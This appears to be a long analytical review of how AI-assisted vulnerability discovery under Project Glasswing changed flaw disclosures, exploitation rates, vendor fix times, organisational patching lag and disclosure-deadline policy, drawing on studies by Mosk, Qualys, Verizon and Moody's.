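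High-impact disclosures rose about two and a half times, so the additional flaws were not mostly trivial. The model also found more than memory errors, which are easy for AI to confirm because they crash the program. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the others.

The firms' own security teams account for about a third of the increase. They found about 4 of the published flaws per firm each month before access and 32 afterwards. Outside researchers did not have the model, but their reports tripled. Many of these reports came from people with no credited discoveries in 2024.

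Established outside researchers shifted from Glasswing firms' code to other vendors' code. Mosk estimates that after the launch, someone who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than someone with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. The drop may partly continue an earlier trend, since the monthly estimates were already drifting down during 2025.

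Other counts also show the surge but don't establish its cause. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major software organisations published about 2,500 serious flaws in July, roughly five times the record before Mythos Preview, but warns that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the increase. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST's forecasters expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year and attributed the increase to changes in reporting as well as AI-assisted discovery.

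Mosk also measures the time between reserving a flaw's CVE identifier and publishing its record. A vendor usually reserves the identifier when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record when it discloses the flaw. For Glasswing firms, the median time fell from 75 days to 22.

The median could fall this far without the firms handling each flaw three times as fast, because adding many quickly published flaws also lowers it. If five flaws are published 60, 70, 75, 100 and 120 days after reservation, the median is 75 days. Adding six published after 5, 10, 14, 17, 20 and 22 days lowers the median to 22 days, although the first five took as long as before. The real data show a similar pattern, in which the number of flaws published within 90 days of reservation rose sharply while the number that took longer barely changed.

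The pattern is good evidence that the firms were not clearing a backlog of old reports. It is weaker evidence about speed, because a vendor that finds a flaw itself may reserve the identifier only once the fix is ready, in which case the measured time would exclude most of the work.

### Whether vendors fell behind on fixes

A vendor that suddenly has several times as many flaws to fix might take longer to fix each one. Mosk looks for this in the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. The programme records the date it reports each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix. Across 658 flaws, the time from report to fix at Glasswing vendors fell by an estimated 28% relative to other vendors, though chance could explain the difference. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

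A second measure, the share of the same reports fixed within 90 days, is much less informative. Before access, Glasswing vendors had fixed 28% in that time. The estimated change is a rise of 13 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 42 points either way, so the vendors could have got much better or much worse on this measure.

The Linux distributions Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which pass other developers' fixes on to their users, also kept up. Their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing flaw stayed at one day after publication. The share of flaws they fixed within 90 days had been 83%, and Mosk can rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points. These figures don't measure when users installed the fixes.

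Both tests can miss a growing backlog of unfixed flaws, because they cover only flaws that became public. If a vendor fixes 30 flaws in 20 days each and leaves another 100 untouched, the records show a fix time of 20 days. Vendors may also prioritize reports from outsiders, which usually come with a deadline, over their own findings.

### Counting exploitation within a fixed period

To compare old and new flaws fairly, Mosk gives each the same amount of time. A flaw counts as exploited within 30 days only if CISA's or VulnCheck's catalog dates the first evidence of exploitation no later than 30 days after publication, and attacks before publication count too. Mosk repeats this for 60 and 90 days.

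Each calculation includes only flaws that had been public for the full period it covers by 28 October 2026, when the data end. A flaw published on 1 August had been public for 88 days by then, so it counts in the 30-day and 60-day results but not in the 90-day result, even if attackers exploited it on the fifth day. Including it because it was exploited, while leaving out unexploited flaws of the same age, would make recent flaws look more dangerous than they were.

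Counting only attacks in the first 90 days removes the right-censoring that made recent groups look faster in the Zero Day Clock, but it leaves out later attacks. The method also cannot correct for late reporting. If the surge in disclosures left investigators less time for each flaw, they would record fewer attacks within the 90 days even if attackers had not changed their behavior.

Late reporting is a particular problem for the Chinese firms. Among flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers are known to have exploited, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 175 days for Chinese firms and zero days for Glasswing firms. In the period Mosk uses for the main comparison, eight flaws at Chinese firms had evidence of exploitation within three months, against 59 at Glasswing firms. The 26 other large firms are a better comparison group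 because evidence about their flaws arrives about as quickly as it does for Glasswing firms.

The table shows how the shares changed at Glasswing firms relative to each group. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Share of Glasswing flaws | Against Chinese firms | Against the 26 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.92 points from 1.42%* | −0.61 points from 1.64% |
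| Exploited within three months | −0.78 points from 1.73% | −1.24 points from 1.89%* |
| Exploited by the day of publication | −0.85 points from 1.20%* | −0.87 points from 1.42%* |
| With public exploit code within three months | −0.71 points from 3.64% | +0.95 points from 3.15% |

The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the decline is no longer clear over three months. The comparison with the other group shows the reverse pattern. Only the fall in flaws already under attack at publication is significant against both groups. Because the programme has just 13 firms, even these results may look more precise than they are, and Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

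### Why a smaller share need not mean fewer attacks

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. The Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The firms disclosed many more flaws after the launch, and attackers may have used few or none of the additional ones, which would explain both results.

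Suppose the firms disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six of them. Then AI helps the firms find 800 more.

| | Disclosed | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| After, dilution only | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% |
| After, dilution and pre-emption | 1,200 | 4 | 0.3% |

In the second row, attackers do what they did before, but the share falls by two thirds. In the third, defenders also find two of the six flaws and fix them before anyone attacks, which is the pre-emption Glasswing was meant to bring. Because the share falls in both rows, only the number of exploited flaws can show whether pre-emption took place.

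The share of flaws already under attack at publication is especially misleading. Vendors learn of many zero-days because somebody detects an attack. A model can find flaws by reading code even when nobody has detected an attack, so publishing many such flaws lowers the share almost automatically.

An unchanged count does not disprove pre-emption either. Mosk expects any effect to arrive late, since attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. There are also only about four exploited zero-days a month at the Glasswing firms. If pre-emption cut that number by a quarter, the expected six-month total would fall from 24 to 18, but a total that low would occur by chance more than one time in ten even without pre-emption. Attackers who lost one flaw might also have switched to another, leaving the count unchanged.

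The count comes only from the comparison with the 26 large firms, so it covers flaws published up to May. "No change" here means that Mosk could not detect a change, and the estimates do not rule out a large one. For exploitation within three months, the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The estimate for flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure is much less precise, and is consistent even with a near-tripling.

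VulnCheck's data also suggest dilution, though not only from Glasswing. Newly listed exploited flaws in its catalog equalled 2.7% of the CVEs published in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Most of that period came before the programme. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic as of November, two of which had known exploitation. Some of the 442 were too recent for the lack of known exploitation to mean much.

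### Exploit code and predicted risk

Public exploit code kept pace with disclosures. Relative to the 26 large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code within three months rose by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not rise detectably. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to bring the best return. If so, more published flaws and more exploit code would not by themselves lead to more attacks.

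The explanation is plausible, but it depends on attackers' capacity staying limited. The PaperCut operator used hundreds of agents to attack organisations in 48 countries. If agents let more groups work at that scale, attackers could start using flaws they now ignore.

EPSS, a daily estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, also stayed level per flaw. Mosk takes this as a sign that the new flaws looked no safer than older ones, so attacks should have increased as disclosures grew. The scores support this only weakly. In the comparison with Chinese firms, the pre-launch average for Glasswing firms, measured one month after a flaw's publication, was only 0.16%, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a doubling. Early scores also partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks rather than whether anyone is attacking it.

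The switch to EPSS version 5 in June probably did not distort the comparison. Mosk scored the same flaws just before and just after the switch, and the average score changed little for either Glasswing or Chinese firms. The two large jumps described earlier therefore seem to have been unusual, at least for these vendors.

### Five cases are too few to measure speed

The study cannot estimate the time from disclosure to exploitation. Of the Glasswing flaws published in the months after the launch, only five had evidence of a first attack that came after disclosure and within 90 days. Even the range from the shortest to the longest of five delays would contain the true median only about 94% of the time. A sample this small could not show whether attackers had become twice as fast or had not changed.

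The results for shares and counts can't replace this measurement because, like the EPSS predictions, they would not change if attacks came sooner within the same 30 days.

More time will help, since Mosk can add longer observation periods and newer flaws without changing the design. But the comparison groups are getting worse. On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider range of vetted security professionals, so large firms outside China now poorly represent firms without access. Chinese firms remain excluded, but evidence of attacks on their products arrives too slowly to make them a useful comparison.

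### Attackers with similar models

Glasswing tested an unusual situation in which a few defenders had a powerful model that attackers lacked. Ho notes that some people considered GPT-5.5, released in late April, about equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. But it scored well below Mythos Preview at exploit writing in CAISI's evaluation, and its public version restricted risky uses.

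The study's timing limits what we can infer from it about the present. In the comparison with the 26 large firms, the three-month period for the latest flaws ended on 29 August. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at about that time, and the PaperCut operator began work two days later. The finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change therefore applies to the months before attackers could freely download a model that Epoch AI has shown can attack Firefox.

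Repeating the experiment for attackers would be hard. Anthropic published the names of its main partners, but attackers don't announce which model they use. An open-weight release also reaches everybody on the same day, which leaves no group without access. Researchers could instead compare kinds of software. If a new model can exploit flaws in web applications but not in hardened browsers, attacks on web applications should speed up after its release while attacks on browsers do not. This comparison would need many more dated attacks than the five in this study.

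### The findings that nobody has published

The flaws in Mosk's data are a small part of what Glasswing found. In May, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most were still secret, partly because the usual practice is to wait 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before giving details.

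Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, even if the partners found nothing more. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's count covers more organisations and only serious flaws. Some of the flaws may also never get a CVE record, since a company can fix its own online service without customers installing a patch.

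Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had patches. The criticism is fair, although secrecy also protects users of unpatched software.

Anthropic has published more about a separate project that uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

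| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is a possible flaw, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of these had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

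So open-source software has a bottleneck that Mosk's tests of fixing speed would not detect. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. The increase is modest, given that many of the early reports were more than five months old by then.

The confirmed flaws may also be less severe than Anthropic's ratings suggest. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings for the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in that ledger in November, about a third of the 629 shown on the dashboard. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without an advisory, which might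 explain part of the gap.

An undisclosed flaw is harmless to users only while no attacker finds it. Other people do find the same flaws, and Garrity counted 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. As attackers gain similar models, they can search the same code and may exploit some flaws before they are patched. Those attacks would appear in the records as zero-days, even if a defender's model had found the flaws months earlier.

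## How long patches take to be installed, and the deadlines set for them

A vendor's fix protects only the machines that install it. Published median patching times for organisations range from 9 to 87 days, mainly because the studies measure different things. In these studies, a minority of machines stay unpatched for months and account for most of the exposure. So for a typical company, patching sooner would reduce exposure more than faster exploit writing could increase it. In June 2026 the US government set a three-day deadline for patching the most dangerous flaws, and its agencies have until 7 December to comply.

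### Why the published medians differ

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study of data breaches, has data from more than 13,000 organisations on the patching of flaws, limited to those in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully patched 26% of the flaws, down from 38%, and left 16% entirely unpatched, up from 12%. They patched the remaining 58% on only some machines.

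Verizon treats a flaw as fully patched only when a company has fixed every machine that had it. It calculates the median patching time for each company, then takes the median across companies, so a small firm counts as much as a large one. The 43-day median almost certainly leaves out flaws that were not fully patched, because companies had fully patched only a quarter of all flaws, and a median that included the rest could not be calculated yet.

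The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Its own analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), reports a much shorter median of 9 days from detection to fix. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately. If a company has ten machines with the same flaw and patches nine on day 9 and the last on day 43, the median is 9 days, even though the company took 43 days to fix the flaw fully.

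The credit-rating agency Moody's (2026), in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region*, found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to fix. The median was 107 days for other flaws and 59 for those used in ransomware attacks. Moody's studied about 9,500 companies and public bodies that issue debt, using data from Bitsight, an affiliate that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Unlike the other two medians, the 87-day figure includes flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which makes it longer.

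Patching time also depends on the kind of machine. Bitsight scans from outside, so its data mostly covers servers and network equipment rather than office laptops. Across 52 prominent flaws that Qualys studied, the median time to patch laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days. The median was 232 days for a flaw in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic server software.

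| Source | Clock starts | A flaw counts as fixed when | Unfixed flaws | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | First detection | One machine is patched | Left out | 9 days |
| Qualys | Listing by CISA | One machine is patched | Left out | 13 days |
| Verizon | Detection | All of a company's machines are patched | Left out | 43 days |
| Moody's | First detection from outside | Scans have not seen it for 15 days | Included | 87 days |

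*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the 87-day figure from a Moody's study published in October. The study uses data from February 2026, so it does not show what happened to patching after the spring. Poireault says half of the flaws were still unfixed three months after disclosure, but Moody's counts from when Bitsight first detects a flaw, which can be days or weeks after disclosure.

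Strictly, patch lag is the time from a patch's release to its installation, but none of these figures counts from the release. Suppose a vendor releases a patch in January, CISA lists the flaw in June and a company installs the patch in July. The patch lag is six months, but counting from CISA's listing gives one month. If attackers have only recently begun to exploit an old flaw, the difference can be several years.

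### Whether organisations became slower in 2025

Qualys also tracked the share of flaws still open at fixed times after CISA listed them. This avoids leaving out flaws that had not yet been fixed. Each reporting year runs from November to October.

| Days after listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
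| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Patching improved between 2022 and 2024, then lost about a year of that progress in 2025. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes the reversal to a heavier workload rather than less effort. The number of records, each representing one flaw on one machine, grew 78% in a year to 527 million. The median time from detection to fix stayed at 9 days, and the mean fell from 32 days to 24.

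The median and the mean are weak support for this explanation because they leave out cases that are still open. Suppose a company closes 96 of 100 cases in an average of 32 days, including five that took 200 days each. If it leaves five such cases open the next year and handles the others as before, its average falls to about 23 days only because the slowest cases are no longer counted. In Qualys' data, the share of closed cases did fall, from 96.4% to 91.1%.

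Qualys's figures for the first week after an organisation detects a flaw are better evidence, because they include both open and closed cases. The share still open after that week rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%, so organisations responded to the flaws they detected at nearly the same pace as before. But the share of cases they had fixed before CISA listed the flaw fell from 16.6% to 12.1%, and they left more cases unfinished at the end.

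The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 different listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, which is only about one every three weeks. But one flaw can affect thousands of machines, and organisations had to install these patches on top of all the others.

Verizon's and Qualys' data end in 2025 and Moody's in February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and the surge in disclosures that followed. Vendors seem to have kept up with writing fixes since then, but no comparable data show whether their customers have kept up with installing them. The number of disclosures overstates the extra work for some software. Microsoft fixed a record number of flaws in three consecutive months, according to Poireault, but a company installs one monthly update on a Windows machine however many flaws it fixes.

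### How much exposure an earlier exploit adds

A simple model shows how patch lag and exploit speed combine. Suppose machines install a patch at a constant rate, with a median of 43 days. Half are still unpatched after 43 days, a quarter after 86, and so on:

unpatched share after t days = 2^(−t/43)

If a working exploit appears on day t, adding up the unpatched share for every later day gives the average exposure per machine, counting machines that already have the patch as zero:

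average exposure = (43 / ln 2) × 2^(−t/43)

The first factor, the average time to install the patch, is about 62 days. It is longer than the median of 43 days because some machines take far longer to patch. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a company that patches twice as fast.

| Exploit appears | Unpatched machines | Average exposure | Exposure with a median of 21.5 days |
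|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 62% | 38 days | 12 days |
| Day 5 | 92% | 57 days | 26 days |
| Day 0.5 | 99% | 62 days | 31 days |

Moving the exploit from day 30 to day 5 adds 19 days of exposure, but moving it from day 5 to half a day adds only about four more, because hardly anyone has patched by day 5. So once exploits arrive within a few days, a much faster AI model does little further harm to a company that patches at this pace, whereas halving the patch lag would cut the company's exposure from 62 days to 31.

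Faster patching could also cancel out the whole effect of AI in this example. If exploits used to appear on day 30 and now appear on day 0.5, the company can return to 38 days of exposure by reducing its median from 43 days to about 27. To reach the 12 days that the faster company had when exploits appeared on day 30, it would have to patch most machines in little more than a week.

The 43 days only approximate the true patch lag, because Verizon counts from detection until a company patches its last machine. Exposure means only that an attack would work, so a machine can be exposed for 62 days without anyone attacking it.

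### The machines that stay unpatched

Organisations patch many machines quickly and then slow down. In Qualys' 2025 data, the share still unpatched fell during the first month at a pace that would halve it about every three weeks. Halving it would take about 12 weeks at the pace seen between day 28 and day 91, and more than ten months at the pace seen in the second half of the year.

Most of the total exposure comes from machines that are still unpatched after four weeks. Interpolating between the points in Qualys' table gives an average exposure of nearly 70 days per machine in the first year after listing, of which about 52 come after day 28. The median time to patch is only about 17 days, which would imply an average of about 25 days if a constant fraction of the remaining machines were patched each day. A company that looked only at its median would therefore greatly underestimate how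 long its machines were vulnerable.

The tail also adds more exposure than faster exploits would. If an exploit appears at the start of this curve instead of on day 28, the average machine is exposed for about 16 more days. Fixing the slow machines by day 28 would cut average exposure by 52 days. Qualys made a similar calculation for Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers were using 30 days before its disclosure. For the average organisation, 44% of the exposure came after day 23. Another 36% came before disclosure, when no patch existed, so no deadline could have helped.

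A day of exposure late in the year is usually less dangerous than one in the first month. Verizon analysed six years of attack data on about 1,000 flaws and found that the chance of attackers using a flaw within the next 30 days falls by about half once it has gone 30 days without an attack, again at 90 days, and again at around nine months. Weighting exposure by this chance would make the first weeks count for more, so exploit speed would matter more than it does in the simple total.

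But attackers keep using some old flaws. Of the 991 listed flaws that attackers had used during the previous year, nearly half were attacked almost every day, and four fifths of those had CVE records from before 2024. Verizon also warns that AI could change how attackers' interest in flaws fades over time. Attackers can maintain only a limited number of exploits at once, and AI may raise that limit.

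Moody's found that sectors with more long-unpatched flaws also had more cyber incidents, but found no clear relationship between a sector's average patching speed and its incidents. Moody's argues that an attacker needs only one way in, so a few neglected machines matter more than the typical one. That explanation fits the exposure calculation. The correlation does not prove it, because organisations with many internet-facing systems are more likely to have an old flaw somewhere (78% of the largest tenth did, against 7% of the smallest) and also offer attackers more targets of every other kind.

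### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA can set binding deadlines for US federal agencies. Its usual deadline for fixing a flaw in its catalog was 21 days, according to Moody's. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones.

The deadline now depends on four criteria. Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, lists them as how exposed the affected system is, whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how severe its effects are. A flaw can meet or fail each one, which gives 16 combinations. If it meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. CyberScoop reports that AI's effect on the time between disclosure and exploitation partly motivated the directive.

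The 180 days that agencies have to start meeting the new deadlines end on 7 December, so there are no results yet. Past performance elsewhere suggests that the three-day deadline will be hard to meet. In Qualys' data, which come mostly from organisations that CISA's deadlines do not bind, 68% of cases were still open a week after listing, and about 44% after 21 days. However, the three-day deadline applies only to the most dangerous flaws, so agencies can move staff to those from the rest. Moody's figures suggest that organisations already do this to some extent, since they fix ransomware-related flaws in 59 days and flaws with no known exploitation in 107.

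The break-ins in the PaperCut campaign began four days after the advisory. A school that patched within three days would have been safe from that campaign, but if it had waited until the seventh day, attackers might already have taken over its server.

That example also shows a weakness in the directive. A flaw cannot meet the exploitation criterion until somebody has seen an attack, so the strictest deadline starts too late for the first victims. This is why the mandatory check for break-ins makes sense. Organisations that want to patch before the first attack have to act on a prediction that the flaw will be exploited, as those in Qualys' data did in the 12% of cases they fixed before CISA's listing.

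Organisations took longer on average to patch 88% of Qualys' 52 prominent flaws than attackers took to exploit them. Attackers had exploited 29 of the 52 by the day of disclosure, so no patching deadline could have prevented the first attacks on those. Organisations were faster on average for only about six of the other 23, which leaves about 17 where a shorter deadline could have helped. For example, attackers first exploited the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, while organisations took 242 days on average to patch it. Organisations that met any deadline under ten weeks would have patched it before the first attack.

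The comparison makes defenders look worse than they are, because the first attack anywhere in the world rarely hits a given organisation's machines. It also uses flaws that Qualys selected because their timelines were complete, which favours well-known ones. Even so, organisations often had enough time to install a patch before attacks began and did not do so.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the companies that make products rather than those that use them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability in their products when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They report in stages, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, including those to remediate vulnerabilities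 "without delay" and distribute security updates.

The act therefore does not set a deadline for a hospital or a factory to install a patch. It can shorten the wait for a fix, and early warnings may help authorities tell users which patches are urgent. The reports could also supply some of the dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found missing from public records, such as when a manufacturer first learned of an attack, but only if the authorities published those dates.

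*Certifying Ghosts* argues that AI agents undermine the act in two ways. If agents probe every product all the time, evidence of exploitation becomes either constant or too faint to notice, and requiring manufacturers to report each case is no longer useful. And if exploits appear sooner than updates can, even updates issued "without delay" will come too late.

The first argument is plausible, but reporting depends on exploitation, not probing. The PHP2Shell attacks showed that few attempts may succeed, so a manufacturer that can tell successful attempts from failed ones still has something worth reporting. The second argument goes too far, because even when an exploit exists from the first day, a machine patched after 30 days is exposed for half as long as one patched after 60. The paper's author works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI defence the paper proposes.

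### What faster patching costs

Microsoft gives companies advice similar to CISA's. *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for IT staff, notes that many organisations used to allow 14 or 28 days for updates. Microsoft now recommends installing them within three days. Its reports label a device "exposed" between the third day and the seventh, and "critical" after that. These are targets, not measurements of how quickly anyone patches.

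The post acknowledges that shorter schedules can disrupt work. An update can fail to install or break a program the company depends on, and most updates interrupt users with a restart. Organisations usually guard against this by updating in stages. Microsoft's *Deploy Windows 11 updates to counter AI-discovered threats* describes how Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's patching service for businesses, sends each update to one group of devices after another. If an update causes problems in the first group, the company can stop it before it reaches the rest.

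Installing a patch in stages takes time, and a short deadline leaves less time to find faults between stages. Suppose a company with 1,000 computers updates 10 on the first day, 100 on the fourth and 890 on the eighth. A faulty update would probably break ten machines, or 110 if the fault took a few days to appear. With a three-day deadline, the company might have one day to watch the first ten before updating everyone. The last 890 machines would be exposed for about five fewer days, but a fault that took two days to appear would reach all 1,000.

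The better choice depends on how often updates fail and how likely an attack is in those five days. If AI makes early attacks more common, the case for patching sooner gets stronger, though it may not do so equally for every flaw. Waiting five days may be dangerous if attackers can exploit the flaw over the internet without a password, but the company could reasonably wait if they would first need an account on the machine. This difference is the strongest argument for a graduated scheme like CISA's over a single short deadline.

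Industrial equipment is harder to patch. Moody's cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that updates to industrial control systems require extensive testing, have to fit into planned maintenance and can interrupt production. Older systems may have no update available. Hospitals have the same difficulty with equipment they cannot switch off while a patient depends on it. Operators of such machines would either miss a three-day deadline or have to shut the machines down, which could do more harm than the flaw.

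In Moody's figures, fewer than a third of utilities and of oil and gas companies had a known exploited flaw that was visible for at least 45 days, compared with more than 60% of educational institutions. This does not show that utilities patch quickly, because Moody's counts only flaws that Bitsight can detect, and Bitsight cannot detect control systems that are not connected to the internet.

Requiring a company to fix every serious flaw within three days may also divert staff from repairing its oldest servers to fixing new flaws that nobody exploits. The exposure calculation suggests that this would be a poor use of their time, because machines still unpatched after a month account for three quarters of the first year's total exposure.

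### Protecting machines that cannot be patched soon

Companies can reduce the danger without a patch. They can disconnect the machine from the internet, let only a few other machines reach it, or switch off the vulnerable feature. They can also put a filter in front of the program to block the requests an exploit would need. Vendors call this virtual patching. Qualys recommends such measures for servers and network equipment, where patches can take months to test and approve.

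Isolating machines that are patched late could greatly reduce exposure, because they account for so much of it. If the organisations in Qualys' 2025 data had completely isolated every machine still unpatched on day 28, the average exposure in the first year would have fallen from nearly 70 days to about 16. No company would get the full reduction in practice, because many of these machines have to stay connected to do their job. Others remain unpatched because nobody knows they exist or who is responsible for them, and a company can't isolate machines it doesn't know about.

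Filters are less reliable than patches because an attacker may get past them by reaching the same flaw in a way their makers did not anticipate. An AI agent that can try many variants of an attack with little effort might get past them more often, though none of the patching studies measures this. Qualys, which sells tools for isolating machines and testing such protections, also cautions that a later change to a company's defences can expose the flaw again.

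Patching statistics account for these measures inconsistently. A server behind an effective filter still counts as unpatched, so a count of unpatched machines can overstate the danger. Moody's treats a flaw as closed when Bitsight has not seen it for 15 days, so a vulnerable machine that its owner had only disconnected would count as closed. A company that isolated all of its old equipment could therefore look much better in Moody's data but no better in a scan from inside its network.

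### Whether AI speeds up installation

The clearest recent improvement in installation speed came from Microsoft's "hotpatch" updates, not from AI. Windows has traditionally needed a restart before a security update takes effect, and companies typically allow users three to five days before forcing one. Hotpatch updates take effect immediately. *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Chris_Tulip, 2026) reports that four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each reached 90% of their devices in half the time it took before. Microsoft turned the feature on by default for eligible business devices from May 2026.

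If companies patch machines at a constant rate, halving the time to patch 90% of them also halves the median time, and so halves the exposure to an exploit that is available from the start. But Microsoft chose the four companies and published no comparison with similar companies that kept the old method. The change also helps only Windows devices, many of which are laptops and office computers that organisations already patch sooner than servers and network equipment.

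Restart-free updates cannot deliver every fix. Microsoft's *September 2026 Windows security update requires a restart for hotpatch-enabled devices* (2026) explains that some of that month's fixes changed components that Windows cannot replace while it is running. An administrator commenting on the announcement by Chris_Tulip described a new laptop on which the update failed and Windows suggested reinstalling the whole system. The complaint illustrates why companies test updates on a few devices first, though it does not show how often such failures happen.

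Halving the time also casts doubt on Verizon's suggestion that patching may have a "speed of light", an upper limit of about 40% of cases fixed in the first week after detection. Organisations fixed only about that share in all four years, but the limit may apply only to how they work now, with restarts, approval meetings and maintenance windows. Qualys draws the same conclusion and argues that companies need automated systems to exceed the limit.

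Qualys sells an AI agent, Agent Val, that tests whether a flaw is exploitable on a customer's machines, triggers protective measures and then tests again. This could save time in deciding what to fix first, especially when thousands of findings arrive at once. But Qualys argues for the agent by citing how slow manual patching is, not by measuring how much sooner customers who use it install patches. The agent would also save little time where patches have to wait because a factory can stop its machines only twice a year.

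Microsoft would be in a good position to measure how AI affects patching, because Windows Autopatch already divides devices into groups. It could let an AI system schedule and check updates for some randomly chosen groups, leave the others on the ordinary schedule, and record how long each group took to update 90% of its devices and how many updates failed.

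## Embargoes, disclosure deadlines and release schedules

When a vendor releases a patch often depends on a deadline that the flaw's finder sets. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that they would cut this deadline from 90 days to 30, Project Zero in stages and Anthropic only for serious flaws. They argue that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, so it may no longer stay secret for 90 days. That is plausible, but neither has published how often this happens. Vendors also resolved only a third of Project Zero's 2026 reports within 30 days.

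### Project Zero's 90-day rule and its replacement

In coordinated disclosure, the arrangement in the mail-server example, the finder agrees not to publish the flaw for a set period, called an embargo, so that users can get the patch before the details come out or at the same time. The deadline gives the finder leverage over the vendor, because the flaw will be published even if the vendor does nothing.

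In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted its *90+30 policy*, which gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met the deadline, the team published the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch, which gave users time to install it. Otherwise, the team published the details on day 90, although a vendor could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. Flaws already under attack had a seven-day deadline.

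In July 2025 Google Project Zero also began to announce each vulnerability report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Willis (2025) wrote that fixes often stall between the company that writes them and the companies that build them into products, such as a chip maker and the phone makers it supplies. With early notice, the phone makers know to expect a fix. The notice lists the vendor, product and deadline but no technical details, and Willis did not expect it to help attackers. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

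On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline is now 90 days and will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The main exceptions are flaws under attack, flaws that others have already made public and cases where the vendor asks for publication.

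| Patch released | Details under 90+30 | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| After day 104 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For vendors that patch quickly, the first step delays publication. If a vendor patches on day 20, the details now stay private for 40 days longer than under the old rule, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Such delays will remain possible until 2028.

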